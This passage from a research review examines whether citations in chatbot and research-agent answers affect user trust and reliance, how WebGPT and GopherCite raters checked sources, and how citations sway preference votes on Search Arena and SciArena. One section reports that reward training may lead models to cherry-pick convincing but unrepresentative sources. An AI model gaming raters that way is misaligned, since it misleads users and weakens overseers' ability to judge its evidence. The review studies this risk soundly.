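| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Its first value is below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree less often when it was wrong and, if anything, more often when it was right. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and between questions, which the regressions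 in the two trust experiments did not fully do.

Sources did not solve overreliance, though. Chatbots usually give an explanation along with their sources. When participants saw both, they still accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same as the 78.2% they accepted when they saw neither. The explanation made wrong answers more persuasive, and the sources roughly cancelled out that effect.

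The same experiment shows that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources cut participants' agreement with it by ten percentage points but raised their rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. If Kim and colleagues had collected only that rating, they would have found that sources make wrong answers look better, much as the trust experiments suggest. Participants' confidence in their own answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43, but this is harder to interpret because someone who caught Theta's error may also feel confident.

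Participants' comments suggest that sources affected trust in two ways. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it, which is how sources are meant to be used. Twenty-nine wrote that they had gone against it when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". But missing links were not a sign of error, since Theta was right just as often without links as with them.

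### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had them. This is far above the click rates in browsing data, perhaps because participants were trying to get a question right and had no other way to look it up.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no sources. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer, perhaps because they skimmed the page or opened the least useful of the three links.

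These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from opening sources. The researchers randomly assigned who got sources, but participants chose whether to open them, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. People who left the sources closed also did slightly better than people who had none. If everyone would have been right 19.5% of the time without sources, those who left them closed account for over two fifths of the total improvement. Their better results could be due to chance, or the web addresses alone may have made some people think again.

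Kim and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a smaller study, in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 11 cases, participants submitted a correct answer even though ChatGPT had made an error, and in seven of those they had checked sources. They checked sources in 30 cases overall, and in four of those they still agreed with a wrong answer. Participants also said they lost confidence when links failed to open or led to irrelevant pages. They noticed bad links, unlike most participants in the larger trust experiments, but they also opened sources much more often.

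### A pilot with mismatched citations

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether people react to a citation that doesn't fit the answer. Six participants in a laboratory in Seoul answered obscure trivia questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers cited a source that supported them, and half cited a real page on an unrelated subject. Participants could open the source with a button before adopting or rejecting the answer. Half of the answers also began with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure".

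Across all answers, whether or not anyone opened the source, participants adopted 60% of those with a matching citation and 55% of those with a mismatched one. When participants opened the source, the rates were 57.8% and 16.1%, which suggests that people who look at a source react strongly to what they find.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Participants adopted 55% of the 120 answers with mismatched citations, or 66. They opened the source for 64 of these answers and adopted 16.1% of those, or about 10. That leaves about 56 adoptions among the 56 answers whose sources they didn't open, so they must have adopted nearly all of them. The same calculation for matching citations gives an adoption rate of about 62% when participants didn't open the source. These rates should be similar, since people who hadn't opened a source should have had little way of knowing whether it matched. If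 the reported figures are averages of each participant's percentages, that could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. With only six participants, the study is best treated as a design for a larger experiment.

Half of the chatbot's answers were correct in each condition, so an answer with a mismatched citation was as likely to be right as any other. Rejecting every such answer would have been a sensible response to the lack of evidence, but it would have meant rejecting as many correct answers as wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the sources usually contained the right answer, so opening them could improve accuracy.

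### Trust as not monitoring

Ding and colleagues base their experiment on an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On their reading, to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage rather than staying to watch the work. The idea appeals to researchers because monitoring is behaviour they can observe without asking people how they feel.

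A citation gives the reader a way to monitor an answer. From this, Ding and colleagues predict that people should trust an answer more if they could check it, even if they don't. They also predict that people who do check should trust it less than people who don't. The first prediction would explain how citations can raise trust even though hardly anyone opens them.

The higher trust in cited answers fits the first prediction, but it fits other explanations equally well. Ding and colleagues also appeal to social proof, the tendency to follow what others appear to endorse. On that account, a citation raises trust because an outside organisation seems to stand behind the answer, not because readers can check it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing answers that link to their sources with answers that only name them. If the chance to check reassures people, links should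 raise trust more than names alone.

For the second prediction, Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but participants gave their rating after they had the chance to hover, so the data can't show whether the doubt or the hovering came first. Some may have hovered because they already doubted the answer, as the theory predicts. Others may have hovered out of curiosity and lost trust because the address looked wrong. A difficult question could also have led to both a doubtful answer and more hovering.

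People may have hovered over citations by accident. Of those who saw one citation per answer, 25% hovered at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. People have more to investigate when there are more citations, but their cursor is also more likely to cross one unintentionally.

Kim and colleagues' data give a little evidence about whether distrust came before or after checking. Participants who opened a source rated Theta's justification lower than those who didn't, which fits the theory. But the gap was 0.79 of a point when Theta was wrong and only 0.25 when it was right. If prior doubt were the whole explanation, the gap should have been about the same in both cases, unless wrong answers already looked more doubtful. A few did, because their explanations contradicted themselves. Still, the difference suggests that some people lost trust because of what they read in the source,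 so checking may be a cause of distrust as well as a sign of it.

Li and Aral found that people who trusted an answer more also clicked more, which seems to be the opposite result but is almost no evidence about whether people check sources. The average page received about eight and a half clicks, and participants had six ratings to give on each page. Each extra point of trust went with about one more click for every nine pages. The calculation also pooled all five groups shown text labelled as AI-generated, and only 19% of those people had references to click on. Each extra point of trust also went with about one second less on the page, which fits slightly better with the idea that trust means not monitoring. Trust accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in either clicks or time.

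A more basic limitation of the theory is that people also open sources out of interest, as users of the research assistant Asta seemed to, and leave them closed when little is at stake. Checking sources is therefore a reasonable measure of distrust only when people have something at stake and no other reason to open the page.

People may also check an answer without opening its sources, for instance by looking at a source's name. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes research in which participants used a chatbot to look for information. They often settled for a familiar website name instead of finding out who was behind the information, and almost none asked the chatbot for evidence.

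### When sources reduce errors

The experiments conflict less once their differences are set side by side.

| Experiment | What varied | Main outcome | Could a source expose a wrong answer? | Did people open sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | references or none; one bad link or none | trust rating | in some cases | not recorded separately |
| Ding and colleagues | zero, one or five citations; valid or random | trust rating | unknown | hovered in 9.77% of cited answers |
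| Kim and colleagues | sources or none; right or wrong answer | agreement with the AI | usually | opened in 26% of cases |
| Sohn and colleagues | matching or unrelated source | adoption of the answer | only if it matched | opened in 50% of cases |

Participants in the trust experiments had no correct answer to find and lost nothing by being wrong. But Kim and colleagues' participants had a question to answer and sources that usually contained the information they needed. Sources can therefore make an answer look better to everyone, while the minority who open them can use them to reject it.

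Whether sources reduce reliance on wrong answers overall depends on the size of these two groups. If k is the share of people who open a source, then

share who accept a wrong answer = k × (acceptance after opening) + (1 − k) × (acceptance without opening)

Suppose that 80% of people would accept a certain wrong answer if it had no sources. Suppose also that a citation raises this to 84% among people who don't open it, and that acceptance among those who do is 63%, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If 26% of people open the source, total acceptance falls to about 78.5%. If only 5% open it, total acceptance rises to about 83%. The two effects cancel out when 19% of people open the source, a higher rate than most of the browsing studies found.

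The rise from 80% to 84% is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' data don't support it. Their participants accepted wrong answers slightly less often when they left the sources unopened (75.8%) than when there were no sources (80.5%). The trust experiments make such a rise plausible, but higher trust ratings don't always lead to more reliance. None of the four experiments shows directly that an unopened citation makes people accept more wrong answers.

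The benefit of opening a source also depends on what the page contains. Kim and colleagues used real and generally accurate sources, so their result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of today's citations than to an estimate of their benefit in ordinary use.

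## What paid raters were asked to check

A rater who skips the source can affect many more people than a reader who does, because developers train models on raters' judgements. OpenAI and DeepMind published detailed accounts of what raters had to do for two early research systems, WebGPT and GopherCite. Both systems are old, and companies may instruct their raters differently today.

### WebGPT's seven steps

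Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions, nearly all of them from "Explain Like I'm Five". While browsing, the model could save extracts from pages, which the software stored with the page's title and domain name. The model then wrote its answer from these extracts. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own extracts, in seven steps:

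1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references the answer relied on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it was supported and how relevant it was.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they did support, and on coherence.
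7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. In the 2023 audit, even common knowledge needed a source, but raters were not asked to check whether the source was reliable.

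The instructions ranked the criteria for the final choice. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information. Citation errors and coherence tied for fourth.

The full check was demanding, but raters could skip much of it. For most of the project, the software required every step in only 10% of comparisons and just the final choice in the rest. Towards the end, the researchers also made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory. They don't report how often raters completed the optional steps. Raters could have checked claims without recording any marks, since a comparison took about ten minutes on average, which is long enough to read two short answers and compare at least some claims with the extracts.

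The researchers used only the raters' final choices to train the reward model, and they merged "much better" with "better". A vote for answer A therefore counted the same whether the rater had found unsupported claims in answer B or had simply liked A's style. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy, possibly because the optional ratings were too sparse. The 19,578 comparisons they released contain the questions, extracts, answers and final scores, but not the claim-by-claim marks, so outsiders can't use them to find out how often raters judged support.

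Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one rater chose a tie and the other had a preference. Five of the 56 raters who supplied the demonstrations and comparisons provided about half of the data.

### Why some comparisons had no citations

Nakano and colleagues also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, after removing all citations and references. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so raters could have used them to tell which answer came from the model. The researchers also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so they hired new raters who had never seen those criteria and gave them about a page of instructions.

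The new instructions reversed the earlier approach to checking. Raters who saw references could rely on them, and mostly judged whether the references supported the answer. Raters who saw none judged whether the answer was true, and had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. They were also told not to click any web address that appeared in an answer.

Raters who saw answers without citations preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the Reddit answers 69% of the time. Raters who saw citations preferred the model's answers to those people had written using the same browser 56% of the time. The difference doesn't measure the effect of citations, because the competing answers, the raters and the instructions also changed. Nakano and colleagues gave more weight to the 56% result, partly because facts are hard to judge without references, even with a search engine.

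### GopherCite's separate question about support

GopherCite backed each answer with a single quotation from a web page, and its software ensured that the quotation matched the page word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) showed raters each answer with its quotation and the page's title. They hid the web address so that raters would judge the evidence by itself, and told raters not to use Google or any other outside tool. Raters who followed these instructions could not fully check the source.

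For each of two answers, the rater decided whether it was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Answers could pass one test and fail the other. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Roman Catholic church in the town. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, since the passage didn't mention fame. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported that statement, but the statement didn't answer the question.

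The definition of "supported" included some judgement of truth, because raters had to reject an answer if they knew it was false. An answer that repeated an error from its source would therefore pass unless the rater knew the right answer.

If only one answer was both plausible and supported, raters were supposed to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose freely, but the suggested criteria favored answers that were helpful, used natural English, or would "make you read less", for example because the evidence was shorter. Raters also had to justify each choice in at least seven words.

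The researchers used these judgements in training, which was not done with WebGPT's claim-by-claim marks. They first trained the model on answers that raters had found both plausible and supported. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer would pass both tests. When the reward model chose the best of 64 drafts, the share of answers that passed both tests rose from 50% to 80% on 115 questions from Google searches. Human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia passed 83.5% of the time. On 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the best version of GopherCite passed 67% of the time. When the system declined the 30% of questions where its score was lowest, the pass rate on the rest rose to about 90% for the Google questions and 80% for the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions.

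One of the baselines also suggests that the raters read the quotations. Menick and colleagues paired each correct answer to the Google questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Only 3.5% of these passed, compared with 83.5% for the same answers with proper evidence. So raters nearly always noticed that a quotation was irrelevant when it was short and they were asked about it directly.

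However, these raters were not typical crowd workers. To join the pool, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of judgements in a trial set, and only 24 of 100 candidates did so in the first round. A random sentence is also easier to reject than a quotation that supports most but not all of a claim, which is a common failure in real systems.

GopherCite's raters got different instructions when they compared its answers with Reddit answers that contained links. The researchers merged the answer, quotation and link into one block of text and dropped the question about support. They told raters not to visit the linked pages but let them consider how reliable a page seemed from its title or address, which came close to asking them to judge citations by appearance. They also told raters that convincing answers were better. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 43% of the time,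 often because of how an answer was structured rather than what it contained.

### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract answers based on common misconceptions. In one set of ratings, raters saw the answers with their quotations and judged whether they were plausible and supported. In the other, raters saw only the answers and judged whether they were truthful, using lists of trusted correct answers and typical wrong ones. The answers were plausible and supported 59.3% of the time but truthful only 22.4% of the time, so at least 36.9% of all the answers were plausible and supported but not rated truthful.

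GopherCite sometimes presented slogans or fiction as fact. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. They should have marked them unsupported under the written rule, but the training examples hadn't covered satire, slogans or fiction.

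Clearer instructions would fix only part of this problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source can easily support the false answer but not the true one. Ordinary negative claims are also hard to support with quotations. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to quote the occupations of every president.

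WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true. Nakano and colleagues credit its preference for reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions. GopherCite's raters did not rate the reliability of sources separately, and their main instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. But the two systems also differed in their underlying models, their training and the way their answers were scored, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters' instructions alone.

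### Sources chosen to persuade raters

Both research teams saw a deeper problem with showing raters only the evidence a model has selected. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. An answer quoting that study would pass the raters' check because the quotation is genuine and supports the claim.

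Training makes this more likely because the reward model picks the answer from many drafts. Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts about a food supplement quote one small positive trial, and the rest quote cautious reviews that found no benefit. A set of 64 independent drafts has a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of including at least one that quotes the positive trial. If raters find a firm claim with a matching quotation more convincing than a hedged one, the reward model will learn to score the firm claim higher. The system could then give the one-sided answer about 73% of the time, even though only 2% of drafts are one-sided. GopherCite's reward model could not correct for this because, like the raters, it received only the quotation.

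There is little direct evidence that this happened. Nakano and colleagues mention early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, such as "When will Walt Disney be reanimated?" Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the wording had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed or rejected the belief. The test also didn't include a model trained without raters' votes, so it can't show that the votes caused this tendency.

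The WebGPT paper warns that the system's answers "appear more authoritative, partly because of the use of citations", which could lead people to rely on it too much, but the paper does not test this. Later experiments on trust give the warning some support, though the average effect of citations was small.

Both teams suggested a remedy called debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the first model's claim. A rater would then see the failed replications as well as the original study.

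### Experts ranking long reports

Checking has become harder since 2022 because deep research agents write reports with far more claims. Hwang, Naik and colleagues studied how well experts' preferences reflect the quality of such reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, at an average of $31 an hour. In the simpler task, which took 45 to 50 minutes, an expert read three reports on a scientific question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference.

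In the longer task, the expert assessed each report in detail before awarding the medals. The expert picked five to eight central claims per report and used the evidence the report provided to judge whether the citations supported them fully or partially. The expert also flagged irrelevant passages and rated how well the report covered the subject. The whole task took 90 minutes, so even a partial check of the citations, together with the other ratings, roughly doubled the time needed.

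Two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on only 55% of the pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference. Hwang and colleagues say that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but even half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Experts weighed the qualities of a report differently. One expert's rankings closely followed their own ratings of citation recall, while another's depended more on relevance and coverage.

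The researchers compared these human judgements with an LLM judge's scores. In the longer task, with questions near the experts' own fields, the judge's citation recall scores matched the experts' overall preferences in 43% of pairs and their direct ratings of citation recall in 63%. Its citation precision scores matched overall preferences in 53% of pairs and direct ratings of precision in 50%. These figures come from only 60 pairs, but the recall result suggests that an overall preference is a poor substitute for asking about citation support. Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences only to compare whole systems, and asking experts separately about any specific quality that matters.

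They also suggest that experts pay attention to citations even when giving a broad preference, because preferences in the longer task tracked the judge's citation scores better than its scores for relevance or coverage. But those experts had just finished checking citations when they awarded medals to show their preferences. In the simpler task, where nobody had asked experts to check citations, the judge's citation scores matched 42% of preferences, compared with 47% for coverage. Among pairs on which both experts agreed, the citation scores matched slightly more preferences, at 58% to 59% compared with 54% for coverage. A well-cited report may also be better in other ways, so even a strong match wouldn't prove that the experts had looked at the evidence.

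In a follow-up study, 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims against excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the LLM judge on whether the support was complete for 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the judge accepted a claim that the person had rejected. Measured against these researchers, the judge erred mostly by approving citations.

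Other recent evaluations divide the work between people and software. For *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, four annotators ranked reports on 100 tasks without knowing which system had written them. Their criteria were readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well the report followed instructions, and did not include citation support. *DEER* (2025) uses an LLM judge with guidance from experts to assess report quality, and software to extract claims and verify them against outside sources. In *CompareDR* (2026), people gave preferences in blinded comparisons. An automated evaluator, which checks some of the evidence, matched their overall choice in 86% of 80 pairs. This agreement is evidence that the evaluator predicts what people like, but it can't confirm that the evaluator's citation checks are right unless the people checked the citations too.

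### How often raters opened a source

The table compares the six rating procedures in the three papers that describe them most fully.

| Procedure | What raters saw of the sources | How they judged support | Time | Opening the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues, two cited answers | extracts, page titles and domains | claim by claim, usually optional, then one overall choice | about 10 minutes per pair | not required; no figure |
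| Nakano and colleagues, against Reddit | nothing | not asked; raters searched the web to check facts | no figure | citations removed; raters told not to click links |
| Menick and colleagues, two cited answers | one quotation and page title per answer | separate yes-or-no judgement, then a choice | none stated in the instructions | address hidden; outside tools forbidden |
| Menick and colleagues, against Reddit | links, with any quotations in the text | folded into one overall choice | none stated in the instructions | forbidden |
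| Hwang and colleagues, ranking only | cited reports | folded into one overall ranking | 45–50 minutes per three reports | no figure |
| Hwang and colleagues, detailed ratings | cited reports and the evidence they provided | 5–8 claims per report, then a ranking | 90 minutes per three reports | no figure |

None of the three papers reports a log of how often raters opened the cited pages. In half of these procedures, the researchers had ruled out opening them. In the others, the time taken roughly limits how many pages raters could have opened. If the reports that the experts ranked had been as long as those from GPT-5 deep research, at 142 statements each, 50 minutes would have allowed about seven seconds to read and check each statement. At that speed, experts could have opened a few sources, but not most of them.

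A log of clicks would show whether raters checked the sources only where they see links. Where the quotation is already on the screen, careful and careless raters may both leave no clicks. Planted errors can test whether raters are checking in both cases. GopherCite's evaluation used random sentences for this purpose, and a harder version could use quotations that support all but one detail of the claim.

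## How citations sway preference votes

WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters followed written instructions about sources. Visitors to public voting sites instead ask their own question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The sites use these votes to rank models, and developers can also use them to train reward models.

Researchers have analysed votes from two of these sites. Among the general public, answers with more citations won more often, even if the citations were irrelevant. Among scientists, answers with irrelevant citations lost more often, and one analysis found that answers with more citations did too.

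### Twelve thousand public votes

Search Arena is a section of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. All but a few of its models search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes that the site collected from users in 136 countries between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Users saw two answers side by side, with clickable citations, and could vote at any point for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The data include the addresses of the pages the models retrieved, but no record of whether users opened any of those pages.

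About a fifth of the questions asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions, which often have no single correct answer. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

Miroyan and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to find which features of an answer were associated with winning. Besides a score for each model, they included the difference between the two answers in a feature such as the number of citations. A positive coefficient means that the answer with more of that feature won more often than the models' scores would predict. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209.

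Converting this to a chance of winning requires an assumption, because the paper doesn't state the scale of the coefficients. It does convert the models' scores to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, but the coefficients can't be in Elo points. A lead of 0.209 Elo points would change the chance of winning by about 0.03 percentage points, far too little to detect in 12,000 votes. They are almost certainly in the units of the original formula, so an answer one unit ahead on citations would win 55% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent:

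1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.209)) ≈ 0.552

The paper describes the differences as "normalized", so one unit is probably a typical difference between two answers rather than one extra citation.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| More citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55.2% |
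| Cites technical sites such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

The link between citations and winning was strongest when users asked for analysis. It wasn't significant when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because they can try the advice and see if it works. Models that cited more sources didn't always win more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash but won 67% of its comparisons, while Flash won 50%.

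### Supporting and irrelevant citations

A preference for more citations would be reasonable if the extra citations supported the answer. To check whether they did, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight question types and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims, matched each claim to its citation, and labelled the cited page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

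Supporting and irrelevant citations were each associated with a similar rise in an answer's chance of winning, from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation. That would fit the browsing studies, in which few people opened sources, but the analysis has several weaknesses.

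The most serious confounder is answer length. A longer answer makes more claims, so it tends to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones. If users preferred longer answers and paid no attention to citations, both coefficients would still be positive. The researchers ran an analysis that included length, number of citations and type of source together, but they used it to adjust the ranking of the models. They don't appear to have held length constant when they compared supporting and irrelevant citations.

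The sample is also too small to show that the two effects are equal. If each of the 780 conversations supplied one vote with a clear winner, and the counts were scaled by their typical spread, each coefficient would have a margin of error of about 0.14. The difference between the coefficients is 0.012, and its margin of error would be roughly 0.20. So the data are compatible with users favouring supporting citations by a fair amount, or with the reverse.

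Even if the coefficients were equal, an irrelevant citation and a supporting one might not add the same amount to the score. Suppose two answers typically differ by four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones. If each coefficient were 0.28 and measured the effect of that typical difference, each supporting citation would add 0.07 to the score and each irrelevant one 0.14.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Experts checked some of them, but the paper gives no error rate. Gemini had no label for partial support, so it put such cases in another category. When the researchers looked at citations labelled irrelevant, they found tangential sources and claims that differed subtly from the cited page. A user could miss such a fault even after opening the source, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a citation to a page on an entirely different subject.

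Random labelling errors would make supporting and irrelevant citations look more alike than they are, because each group would contain some of the other. But these errors couldn't easily explain the whole result. If users liked supporting citations and were indifferent to irrelevant ones, the two groups would look equally attractive only if the labels were little better than chance.

The researchers also had to leave out conversations whose cited pages they couldn't download for technical, access or licensing reasons, so answers that cite paywalled newspapers and journals may be underrepresented. Contradictions are probably much rarer than the other two kinds, so the lack of a significant effect could mean that users didn't care about them, or that there were too few to tell.

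Miroyan and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations. An answer may have more citations because the model searched more thoroughly, and users may have liked the information it found. One of Perplexity's models cited more sources when it was set to retrieve more material from the web, and it won 63.9% of its comparisons on that setting, compared with 57.6% on the medium setting.

The researchers came closest to separating the effect of search from the effect of citations when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where they hid the citations, users preferred the version with search in 143 comparisons and the version without it in 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search faced all the search models, losing 126 comparisons and winning 90. Visible citations may have helped the search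 models, but the opponents and questions also differed. People on Search Arena more often asked about current facts, which a model without search is less likely to know.

### Scientists' votes

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific research, such as "What are the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for therapeutic development?" The paper *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 20,832 votes from the site. In the first phase, the voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Later votes came from the wider research community.

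The site removes several differences that complicate Search Arena's results. It runs one search for each question and gives both models the same 30 extracts from papers, so neither can win by searching better. The models write in plain text, and another model then puts the citations in a standard format at the ends of sentences. Voters still see differences in how the models used the papers.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis of citations with the same extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039, which would raise an even chance of winning to 51%. They then used the model o4-mini to sort the citations into those that supported the answer and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations (a 54% chance of winning) and −0.154 for the others (46%).

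Length can't explain this pattern. Longer answers won slightly more often on SciArena too, with a coefficient of 0.141, so length alone would have made both kinds of citation appear to help. The negative coefficient for bad citations suggests that voters noticed something wrong with the answers containing them. They may have noticed the citations themselves or faults that often accompany them, such as vague or mistaken claims. The researchers examined 100 answers that had done badly and found that conflict with the cited papers was one of five common faults.

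Unlike Search Arena's analysis, this one puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in the same group, so it can't show whether voters objected to both.

### The same site with more controls

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed SciArena's votes with a more elaborate model. They used 12,249 comparisons that had a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. Their regression accounted for differences between models, subjects and types of question, and it estimated the effects of five features at once: number of citations, source diversity, source age, answer length, and how much of the answer's content was missing from the other answer.

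Each reported effect is the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that lead typically varies.

| Feature | SciArena, 12,249 comparisons | ResearchQA, 169 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 points (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations | −3.5 points (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 points (−12.9 to −0.1) |
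| Older sources | +0.7 points (−0.3 to 1.7) | not measured |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Longer answer | −1.2 points (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 points (13.9 to 29.0) |
| More unique content | +4.2 points (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 points (−8.7 to 8.2) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On SciArena, the penalty for more citations is statistically well established, but the benefit of diverse sources is only just distinguishable from zero.

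The two results fit together once it is clear what diversity means. Hou and colleagues measure it by entropy, which depends on how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources:

diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum covers all its sources. If an answer cites four papers once each, every share is a quarter and the diversity is 2. If it cites the same four papers twice each, it has eight citations, but the diversity is still 2. If it cites eight papers once each, the diversity is 3.

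The 3.5-point penalty applies when the number of citations rises but diversity stays the same, as when four papers are each cited twice instead of once. It therefore seems to be mostly a penalty for citing the same papers repeatedly. Adding new papers raises both measures. If both rose by one standard deviation, the estimates would imply a loss of about 1.8 points, and the loss could be smaller if the new papers also brought unique content.

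Hou and colleagues measure answer length in characters, apparently including the citations, which SciArena shows as names and years, such as "Wei et al. 2023a". Ten extra citations take up more than 150 characters, so an answer of the same total length has about 25 fewer words of content. Strings of names can also make the answer harder to read.

ResearchQA is a collection of research questions based on survey articles, with votes from 31 annotators who had or were working towards a PhD. Hou and colleagues could use only 169 of its comparisons. The annotators again favoured diverse sources and fewer citations. They also penalised answers in which a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list, or an entry had no citation in the text. Readers can notice these mismatches without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the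 claims.

The ResearchQA estimates are less reliable than their size suggests. Every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one model had more mismatched citations and also wrote worse answers, the estimated effect of the mismatches would include some of the effect of the worse answers.

### Why the results differ

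The public and scientific votes seem to conflict on whether more citations help and whether irrelevant citations help. These two conflicts may have different explanations.

| Analysis | Voters | More citations | Supporting citations | Irrelevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | general public | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues | researchers | 51% | 54% | 46%, including contradicting ones |
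| Hou and colleagues, SciArena | researchers | 3.5 points lower | not measured | not measured |
| Hou and colleagues, ResearchQA | annotators at PhD level | 6.5 points lower | not measured | not measured |

Much of the disagreement about the number of citations comes from statistical controls. Zhao and colleagues found a small benefit from more citations and Hou and colleagues found a penalty, although both analysed votes from the same site, with the same voters, task and access to sources. The main difference was that Hou and colleagues gave separate credit for diverse sources and unique content, which often come with extra citations. They also left out answers with no citations. If scientists dislike such answers, leaving them out would remove one of the advantages of having more citations.

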